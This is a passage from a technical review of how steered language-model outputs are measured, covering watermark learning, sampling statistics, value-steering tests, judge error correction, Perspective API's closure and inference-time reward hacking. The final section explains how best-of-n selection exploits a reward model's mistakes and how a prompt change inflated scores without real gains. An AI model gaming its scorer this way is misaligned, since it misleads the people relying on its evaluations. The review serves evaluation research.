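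Other watermarks leave the average probabilities unchanged. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced one for future Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The software still draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, but it uses the key and the preceding words as the source of randomness. No word becomes more common on average across many contexts, so this kind of watermark shouldn't shift a criterion rate. It also doesn't change the logits, so the log-odds test wouldn't detect it.

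#### When a model learns the watermark

A watermark begins as a pure decoding effect, but training can move it into the weights. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained copies of Llama 2 7B to imitate a watermarked version of the same model. One group of copies learned to match the watermarked token probabilities, and the other learned from 640,000 samples of watermarked text. All the copies then generated text by ordinary sampling, with no bias applied.

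The table gives the median p-value for 200-token outputs with a bias of 2 and a green share of 25%. The p-value is the chance that unwatermarked text would contain at least as many green tokens. For the model before training, the median was 0.5.

| What the green list depends on | Bias applied | Student of probabilities | Student of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
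| The previous token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The previous two tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fixed list is an ordinary logit bias on a quarter of the vocabulary, and the students reproduced it about as strongly as the decoding software did. Counting green tokens couldn't show whether the software had added the bias or the model had learned it. Someone with the weights could find out by running the model with the software's bias turned off. The more complicated patterns were harder to learn, although training one student five times as long on the two-token version lowered its p-value from 0.1 to 0.012.

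Watermarks that don't favour any token on average can pass to a student too. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to maths problems with each of three such watermarks, and once without any. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on each set of solutions. To look for the watermark, they fed the training solutions back to the student and checked whether its top predictions followed the secret key. All three watermarks left a clear trace. The students trained on watermarked solutions got 75% to 80% of arithmetic problems right, and the control got 75.5%, so a benchmark score would not have revealed the watermarks.

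Fine-tuning a model on data that includes a small amount of watermarked text can leave a detectable trace. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detection with a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data carried the watermark. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student model acquired a watermark from numerical scores alone, without being given any watermarked text.

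How long a learned pattern lasts seems to depend on the method. Gu and colleagues' student models lost the pattern after further training on normal text, but the pattern in *Radioactive Feedback* remained detectable after continued training.

A learned watermark can also point to the wrong model. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with few safeguards, on watermarked replies from Llama 2-Chat. On a set of harmful questions, the trained Alpaca gave harmful replies 71% of the time, while Llama 2-Chat gave none. The median p-value of those harmful replies on the watermark test was 0.002, so the test could have wrongly attributed them to Llama 2-Chat.

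## Measuring how often outputs meet a value criterion

The tests in the previous section can show that a model's outputs have changed, but not whether they have become kinder, safer or more cautious. To find that out, a researcher has to write a criterion, choose prompts, sample several outputs for each prompt, score them and summarise the scores. The choices made at each step affect the final number.

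### Writing the criterion

A value such as "security" needs a definition before anyone can score whether an output meets it. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) includes instructions for writing such a definition from a behaviour guideline. The definition has to describe a single disposition that a reader can observe in the reply, and the opposite has to be a coherent way to behave rather than bad behaviour. It should leave out balancing words such as "appropriately" unless the guideline requires them. "The reply recommends the option with less risk to the user" meets these conditions, since a sensible adviser might recommend the riskier option. "The reply is appropriately cautious" doesn't, because it leaves each scorer to decide what is appropriate.

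The criterion must also be about what the reply recommends, not which values it mentions. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job. "Security matters, but hand in your notice tomorrow" mentions security but advises against it. "Stay until you have six months' savings" favours security without using the word. A scorer that counts mentions gets both wrong. This mistake matters particularly when testing a logit bias, because a positive bias on "safe" and "secure" produces more mentions even if the advice stays the same.

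Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, distinguish mentioning a value from supporting it. Their scorer detects which values a text raises, then labels each one +1 if the text encourages acting on it, −1 if the text discourages acting on it, and 0 if the text discusses it neutrally. Only a +1 should count towards a criterion such as "favours security". The criterion "puts security above self-direction" is stricter, because the reply must favour security where the two conflict.

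### Choosing prompts and sampling outputs

How often a model's outputs meet a criterion depends on the prompts as well as the model. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) provides 100,000 prompts made from the first halves of sentences on the web. The sentences come in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, because toxic text is rare on the web. In 25 samples per prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. At those rates, the overall figure for the same model would be 52% on a test set with 10% toxic prompts and 68% on one with 50%.

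Difficult prompts expose failures with fewer samples, but results on them are weak evidence about ordinary use. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) examined 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations and found a conflict between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. A test containing only such conflicts therefore covers only about a quarter of requests for personal advice.

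The outputs should come from the decoding settings the model will use in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from one third to one across the questions. Ordinary sampling scores 67% on average, but greedy decoding scores 75% because it always gives the more likely answer, which is right on three quarters of the questions. Greedy decoding also hides any bias too small to change which token scores highest.

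### Five ways to summarise the scores

Suppose a scorer gives each output a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or above counts as toxic. Model A's outputs score 0.05 in 98% of cases and 0.9 in the other 2%. Model B's outputs always score 0.3.

| Measure | What it reports | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion rate | Share of all outputs that pass (here, aren't toxic) | 98% | 100% |
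| Mean score | Average toxicity of all outputs | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Win rate | Share of head-to-head comparisons won (here, by the less toxic output) | 98% | 2% |
| Expected maximum toxicity | Highest toxicity among 25 outputs to a prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one toxic output in 25 | 40% | 0% |

Model A looks better on mean score and win rate, and Model B looks better on the other three measures. Which measures matter more depends on the use. Someone who reads one reply at a time may prefer A, while a company that can't tolerate any toxic output would choose B.

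A win rate is useful when a judge can compare two replies more reliably than it can score one, but it doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable. The rate also depends on the opponent and on how ties are counted. In the results described earlier, ties counted in favour of ARGS.

The 40% in the table is 1 − 0.98²⁵, which assumes that every prompt has the same 2% risk. If a tenth of the prompts had a 20% risk and the rest had none, the criterion rate would still be 98%, but the toxicity probability would be only 10%. If 2% of prompts always produced toxic text and the rest never did, the toxicity probability would be 2%. Converting one measure into the other therefore requires knowing how the risk varies between prompts.

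#### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues introduced two metrics, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, which researchers later used to test DExperts. The results below are for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Ban on a list of offensive words | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fixed bias towards non-toxic tokens | 0.46 | 0.39 |
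| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The fixed bias, which Gehman and colleagues learned from labelled text, did slightly better than the word list, but both did much worse than further training. PPLM has the best scores, but it took 14 seconds per output, so the researchers sampled only 10 outputs per prompt instead of 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, a probability of 0.17 over 10 outputs would become 0.37 over 25, which is worse than further training. The true increase is probably smaller because risk varies between prompts, but the table isn't enough to show that PPLM was the best method. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, also uses 10 outputs per prompt, so its toxicity probabilities aren't comparable with those over 25. It adds average toxicity, which doesn't rise simply because more outputs are sampled.

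The scores came from Perspective API, a free classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw had already retrained the classifier without assigning version numbers. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in 2023, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. Toxicity figures from different years may therefore not be comparable, and after the closure nobody will be able to score new outputs with the same tool.

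#### Rare failures

Even 25 outputs per prompt is a small sample compared with what a deployed model writes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that many prompts have a small chance, often below 1%, of producing a given bad output. Much of the risk comes from the prompts with the highest chances, so the paper estimates how those chances grow with the number of prompts. The 99th percentile is roughly the highest chance to expect among 100 prompts, and the 99.99th is roughly the highest among 10,000.

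A test with no failures can also leave a sizeable risk. If all 500 independent outputs pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 6,000 failures per million outputs.

### How uncertain the result is

Suppose that 60% of 500 unsteered outputs and 72% of 500 steered outputs meet the criterion. If all the outputs are independent, each rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of outputs. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

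1.96 × √( 0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 500 ) = 0.058

The gain is therefore 12 points, plus or minus 5.8.

Outputs to the same prompt usually aren't independent, because some prompts are easier than others. With m outputs per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 500 outputs come from 100 prompts with five samples each, and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3, so each set of 500 contains about as much information as 167 independent outputs. The margin grows by a factor of √3 to 10.1 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points.

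#### What pairing gains

This calculation assumes that the steered and unsteered models received different prompts. If both receive the same prompts, the researcher can subtract the unsteered pass rate from the steered pass rate on each prompt and average the differences. A prompt that is easy for both models then no longer adds noise. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 differences divided by √100, which accounts for having several outputs per prompt.

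How much this helps depends on how strongly a prompt's chance of passing with steering correlates with its chance of passing without it. The last three rows below assume a correlation of 0.8.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Outputs per model | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 different prompts for each model | 1 | 500 | ±5.8 |
| 100 different prompts for each model | 5 | 500 | ±10.1 |
| The same 100 for both | 5 | 500 | ±5.8 |
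| The same 100 for both | 25 | 2,500 | ±4.5 |
| The same 500 for both | 1 | 500 | ±4.5 |

With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the margin in the third row would be ±7.7. Drawing 25 outputs for each of 100 prompts gives the same precision as drawing one for each of 500 but takes five times as many outputs, so adding prompts is usually better. Measuring something like toxicity probability still requires several outputs per prompt.

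Wang (2025) reports similar gains on real tests in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models was 11 points with separate questions and one answer per question. Either pairing the questions or averaging over several answers reduced it to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

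#### Hidden sources of error

Prompts can be related too. Miller found that clustered standard errors, which allow for this, were three times the usual ones on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Value tests have the same problem when they include several versions of one dilemma. Rakshit and colleagues' 4,941 scenarios, for example, include paraphrases, so they provide less evidence than 4,941 independent scenarios would. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that even clustered standard errors come out too small when there are few groups, so thousands of outputs from five dilemmas would still give a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

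Collecting more outputs does not remove all uncertainty, because the result also depends on choices such as the judge and the wording of its prompt. In tests of safety and ideology, Messing (2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for these choices. In the safety test, about 60% of the variance in the average came from differences between the three judges, both overall and in how they reacted to particular replies. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

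Part of this error cancels when the same judge scores both steered and unsteered outputs, since a strict judge lowers both rates. It doesn't cancel if steering also changes something else that affects the judge's scores, such as tone.

### Criteria with no single right direction

Less toxicity is nearly always better, but more emphasis on security or independence may not be. Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Security conflicts with self-direction, and power conflicts with universalism, which means concern for the welfare of all. Moral foundations theory organises moral judgements around concerns such as care and fairness. People differ in how much weight they give these values, so a measure needs a target for how strongly outputs should express each one.

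#### A target strength

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measure how strongly a text supports a value on a scale from −10 to 10. When they asked language models for this number directly, the models often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value, with a sign-flip rate of 48%. They instead have a judge rank the text among five reference texts with known scores, and repeat this three times with different reference texts. They then use the Plackett–Luce model to find the score that best fits the rankings. (With two texts, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier.) Ranking reduced the sign-flip rate to 29%. On which of two texts expressed a value more strongly, it agreed with human labels 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.4% for direct scoring.

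Kim and colleagues then steered ten models, mainly with prompts, towards four strengths from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". Across 32 values from theories including Schwartz's and moral foundations, the effects were often stronger in one direction than the other. Hedonism rose when they asked for more of it but hardly fell when they asked for less. Security moved mostly downwards, because the models already expressed it strongly. Conformity barely moved in either direction. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were hard to steer, while Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most. Gemma 3 also judged the outputs, so its result deserves some caution. Adding vectors to hidden states gave only limited control.

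These experiments report the steering gain, which is the steered score minus the unsteered score. The gain shows how far the score moved, but not whether it reached the requested strength. If someone asks for slight support and gets extreme support, the gain is large even though the control is poor. The average score can also mislead. If the target is 4 and half the replies score −2 while the other half score 10, the average is exactly 4 but every reply is 6 points off. The share of replies within 2 points of the target, which is an ordinary criterion rate, would be zero.

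#### A person's value profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh took the target from a person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire, which gives a profile of scores for 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's theory. They chose 152 varied profiles from a sample of 959 Americans and had models give advice in situations where values conflict. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed every value, and the researchers compared these ratings with the profile, counting only values relevant to the situation.

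Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values. For n values without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a value's rank in the profile and in the reply. (This ρ is unrelated to the within-prompt correlation above.) If a person ranks four values as security, benevolence, achievement and stimulation, and a reply swaps the first two, then Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. A reversed order gives −1.

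Rank correlation ignores size, so a reply that rates the values 6, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one that rates them 6, 5, 4 and 3. The researchers therefore also use Jensen–Shannon divergence. It turns the profile and the ratings into distributions, P and Q, and averages the KL divergence of each from their midpoint M:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is the same in both directions and always finite, unlike KL divergence. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The targeted prompt names the two relevant values that matter most to the person, along with any that matter less than average.

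| Method | Rank correlation (higher is better) | JS divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 |
| Prompt with the full profile | 0.292 | 0.152 |
| Steering vectors | 0.336 | 0.151 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 |
| LoRA training | 0.377 | 0.139 |
| Steering vectors and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 |
| LoRA training and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 |

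On average, steering vectors alone did slightly worse than a targeted prompt, but combining them worked better than either alone. Replies matched the profiles of people who care most about others' welfare better than those of people who put power or achievement first.

The targeted prompt nearly tripled the rank correlation, but people who read the replies noticed a smaller change than that might suggest. In a check with 51 participants, the prompt raised the average rating of the chosen values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. A rank correlation can rise a lot through small changes in order.

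#### A population's range of views

Sometimes the criterion is that a model's answers should match the distribution of answers in a population. If 60% of people would answer yes to a question, a model that always says yes gives the most common answer but misrepresents the other 40%. Evaluators have to compare the distribution of many outputs with the population's, because a single output can't meet or fail this criterion.

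*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a model's answers match people's, how many relevant values a reply covers, and how often a reply reflects a requested value. Its method uses steering vectors to write comments from several viewpoints, which another model then combines. On general questions with LLaMA2-13B, this method came closer to people's answers than one based on prompted personas, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.25 compared with 0.38. The two methods were almost tied on coverage (30.3% against 30.0%) and requested values (37.3% against 37.7%). A claim that steering makes a model more "pluralistic" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these goals improved.

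### Stated and enacted values

Asking a model about its values takes less work than scoring its advice, but its answers may not match the advice. *STONIC* (2026) tested 35 model configurations and found that the values a model endorsed in isolation predicted its choices between conflicting values in only ten of them. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) asked models to pick the action that best fits a given value, and separately to answer as a person who holds that value strongly. Accuracy fell by up to 10% under the second instruction, even on questions models had answered correctly under the first.

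Rakshit and colleagues measured the gap in free text. For each scenario, a model first stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, and their scorer labelled the advice on the same scale. The alignment rate is the F1 score between the two sets of labels, averaged over the three labels so that rare ones count equally. The alignment distance adds up the differences and divides by the largest possible total:

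D = (1/20) Σ |vₖ − aₖ|

Here vₖ is the stated label for value k and aₖ is the enacted label, and each can be −1, 0 or +1. If the model said to encourage two values, but its advice discourages one and is neutral about the other, the distance is (2 + 1)/20, or 0.15.

GPT-4o had an alignment rate of 0.451, compared with about 0.30 for random labels, and a distance of 0.169. Having the model reason step by step first made both slightly worse, at 0.422 and 0.179. On a smaller set of scenarios, reasoning also lowered the rate for Llama and Qwen models but raised it for Gemini 3 Flash. Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, so scoring the reasoning would have counted values that the user never saw.

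The measure probably exaggerates the gap, because it treats a value missing from the advice as neutral. If a model endorses six values and writes a short reply that acts on two of them, the distance is 4/20, or 0.20. That is larger than GPT-4o's average, even though the reply doesn't contradict the model's stated values. To find contradictions, one could count only the values that a model endorses and then advises against.

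### Steering over a whole conversation

Most of the results so far come from single replies. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tested whether steering lasts when a conversation continues and the user pushes back. They wrote ten scenarios, five of which set self-direction against security, such as whether to leave a stable job for a freer but less certain one. The other five set universalism against power, such as whether to spend a budget on the whole organisation or on one's own department.

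Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B played the assistant, and Gemma 4 31B played the user. Each conversation lasted ten turns. In one condition neither side pushed towards a value, and in two only the user did. In the other four, the researchers steered both sides, either towards the same value or towards opposite ones. Five runs of each combination produced 2,850 conversations.

They steered the assistant in four ways. One was a system prompt asking it to favour a value. Another added a reminder whenever a separate model judged that the assistant was drifting. The third was contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state h. The last adjusted the strength of that vector at each turn:

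α′ = α · σ(−h·v)

Here α is the full strength, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The strength is α/2 when the hidden state is neutral and falls as the state moves in the desired direction.

#### The two metrics

Liscio and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the ten Schwartz values from the model's hidden states. At each turn t, relative alignment Aₜ is the standardised score for one value minus the score for its opposite. Temporal effect is the average over the T turns, and net drift is the change from the first turn to the last:

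TE = (1/T) Σ Aₜ

ND = A_T − A₁

Without steering, all three models on average favoured self-direction over security, and universalism over power. A positive score below means the favoured value is ahead.

#### Which side prevailed

When only the user pushed towards a value, the assistant tended to follow. Steering it in the same direction as the user usually added little, though prompts had some extra effect on Llama-70B. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the temporal effect was towards the model's favoured value in 39 of 48 cases, whether the user or the steering was pushing towards that value. Testing in only one direction can therefore make a preference the model already had look like an effect of steering.

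#### Effects that faded or reversed

The table shows what happened when a system prompt favoured self-direction and the user pushed for security.

| Model | Relative alignment | Net drift | Net drift with only the user pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2.10 at turn 1, then 0.1 to 0.4 | −1.96 | −1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.13 at turn 1, 0.40 at turn 10 | −0.73 | +0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Between 0.55 and 0.83 throughout | +0.29 | +0.09 |

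All three models have a positive temporal effect, but for Qwen most of it comes from the first reply. The last column shows that Qwen's score also dropped by 1.18 without any steering of the assistant, so only the remaining 0.78 can count as fading of the steering effect. For Llama-70B, the whole drop can count as fading, because its score didn't fall when only the user pushed.

Some effects reversed during the conversation. When the system prompt and the user both pushed Llama-8B towards power, its score moved towards power for three or four turns, then moved back and reached the universalism side by turn 7. With the reminders, the score stayed on the power side. With either kind of vector, it drifted back towards zero without a lasting reversal. Vectors generally reverted less than prompts when the researchers steered against a model's preference, but in some directions they made the text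 degenerate into repetition.

#### What the study leaves open

The probe estimates values from hidden states, and Liscio and colleagues didn't check its estimates against human judgements of these conversations. The results therefore don't show how often replies met a value criterion or how many gave different advice. Relative alignment is a difference between two scores, so a fall could mean that self-direction weakened, security strengthened, or both. How far the pattern extends is unclear, because the study used only five scenarios per trade-off and a single user model.

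The study tests prompts and activation vectors, not logit bias. A fixed logit bias would act at every step of every turn, but its effect might still vary over the conversation, as the fixed vector's did. The probe would also be a poor test of a logit bias. The researchers reran the finished conversation through the model without steering before applying the probe, so a bias could affect the score only through the words it had changed. A direct test would involve steering towards both values, scoring the advice at each turn, and treating each scenario, rather than each reply, as the independent unit.

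## Errors in the scorer

In the earlier example, the share of outputs that passed rose from 60% without steering to 72% with it. These are the shares that the scorer passed, and scorers make mistakes. A scorer's sensitivity is the share of outputs meeting the criterion that it passes. Its specificity is the share of outputs failing the criterion that it rejects. If θ is the true criterion rate, then

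observed rate = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

The second term counts bad outputs that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen devised this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

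| Outputs | Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 57% |
| Steered, same scorer errors | 72% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 74% |
| Steered, more false passes | 72% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% |

If the scorer has the same error rates on both sets, the true gain is 17 points rather than the measured 12, because passing bad replies and failing good ones both shrink the measured difference. In the last row, steering has made every reply sound warmer, and the scorer passes half of the bad replies instead of a fifth. There is then no true gain, although the measured gain is still 12 points.

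Researchers need to validate the scorer separately on steered and unsteered outputs. People can label a random sample of each without knowing which outputs were steered, and researchers can then use the labels to calculate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity for each set.

### How many labels it takes

The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

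[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n outputs, and q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ good and m₀ bad human-labelled outputs. With 500 independent outputs per condition, and 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs for each, the corrected gain of 17 points has a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 5.8 for the uncorrected gain of 12 points. In the last row of the table, the change is −2 points, plus or minus 19, so a study of this size couldn't rule out a sizeable gain or loss.

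Using the human labels to measure the criterion rate directly, without a judge, can be better. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that both must exceed about 0.85 before the judge reduces the variance. When both are 0.9, the judge helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two replies is better, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

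Rare failures are especially hard to measure. Suppose 1% of outputs contain an insult, and the scorer catches 90% of insults but also flags 5% of harmless outputs. The scorer then flags 5.85% of outputs, and about 85% of those are false alarms. If steering removed every insult, the scorer would still flag 5% of outputs.

### Sharing one correction between two sets

One shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every comparison. This is valid if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an output is good or bad, and not on its style or length. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the shortcut can fail otherwise. The paper compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, so the true difference was known. The figures are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

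| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse and still gave a 95% interval that excluded zero. It divides by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For Gemma 3's answers, J was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were then about 100 points wide.

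PPI++ starts with the share of human-labelled outputs that people passed, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all outputs and its pass rate on the labelled ones. If people pass 55% of the labelled outputs, and the judge passes 70% of those and 72% of all outputs, a fraction of 0.4 gives an estimate of 55.8%. As the judge gets worse, the fraction approaches zero and the estimate approaches the human pass rate. In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size, so it can't fully correct for a poor judge.

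Fiedler compared two models rather than steered and unsteered outputs from one model, but the same problem arises whenever steering changes how easily a judge can tell good outputs from bad ones. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each set, the difference in J between the sets, and whether the sets share a correction. If J is low or differs a lot between the sets, the remedy is to make a weaker claim rather than pick the estimator with the best result.

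### The Perspective API case

Toxicity research has relied heavily on one scorer, Perspective API, which produced most of the toxicity results described so far. Starting in 2017, it scored short texts for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. The classifier covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training data.

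Perspective's toxicity scores had known biases. It scored each text without its context, and in Jigsaw's own early tests it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Another study found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A steering method could therefore lower measured toxicity by making the model avoid any mention of minorities or write its insults in Hindi.

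#### Silent retraining

Jigsaw didn't announce every update, and users couldn't go back to an earlier version. The rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts mentioned earlier comes from *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), which reports a 49% fall in prompts labelled toxic, though the counts in its own table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. Some of the old labels were plainly wrong, so the new version may well have been better. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that", for example, dropped from 0.84 to 0.11.

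Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the existing outputs of all 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for only 13 models, but this changed the rank of 24. One older OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

The problem also affected UDDIA, a decoding-time steering method published in late 2022. Its expected maximum toxicity was 33.2% in the original paper, but 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text. The UDDIA paper had copied its competitors' results from the DExperts paper, which used an earlier version of the classifier. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to those competitors than in the published comparison. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their outputs and the date of scoring, and to rescore all compared methods at the same time.

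#### The closure and what could replace it

Jigsaw attributes Perspective's closure on December 31, 2026 partly to lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to compare a new classifier with the old one. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or fixed versions of calibrated open-weight classifiers.

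They also set out ten requirements for a successor, including a citable version for every result, a clear statement of what it measures, scores that reflect how much people disagree, and funding that doesn't depend on one company. According to their review, no existing classifier meets even the first two. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it has the same definition of toxicity. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service can change while its name stays the same. Llama Guard and similar models take their definition from a prompt, so their results depend on who wrote it.

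### When steering favours the scorer's mistakes

If the same reward model both steers the outputs and scores them, steering favours outputs that the model scores too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

Suppose a reward model gives ordinary outputs scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. True quality equals the score for the bottom 95% of outputs, but the top 5% have a true quality of 0. Best-of-n then has an average score of n/(n + 1) and an average true quality of 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ · n/(n + 1).

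| Outputs drawn (n) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

This reward model is right 95% of the time on ordinary outputs, but when it chooses the best of 50 samples, it picks a worthless output 92% of the time. The score keeps rising as the number of samples grows, even though quality peaks at four samples. Validating the reward model on unsteered outputs would have missed nearly all of this problem.

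#### Experiments with best-of-n

Khalaf and colleagues tested this using an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, in some cases with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each small model selected from up to 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, as the number of replies (n) grew, the AlpacaRM score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's throughout, and the unsteered model was the best choice.

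The paper's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as steering gets stronger. This does not make the rise and fall inevitable, as the paper claims, because quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, which still ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. A reward model's average error therefore matters less than whether it overrates the outputs that steering favours.

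Changing a prompt can also raise a score without making the model better at the task. *Optimizing the Score* cites a 2026 study in which an altered prompt raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

#### Stopping earlier and using another evaluator

One remedy is to steer less. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of outputs with both reward-model and true scores to find the n at which true quality peaks. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which favours high scores without always choosing the highest. In an artificial test where the reward model was wrong about only the top 5% of replies, tuned soft best-of-n gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. But HedgeTune needs true scores from people or a better model at least once.

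Adding a safety filter isn't enough, since selection can also favour the filter's mistakes, as Wachi and colleagues found.

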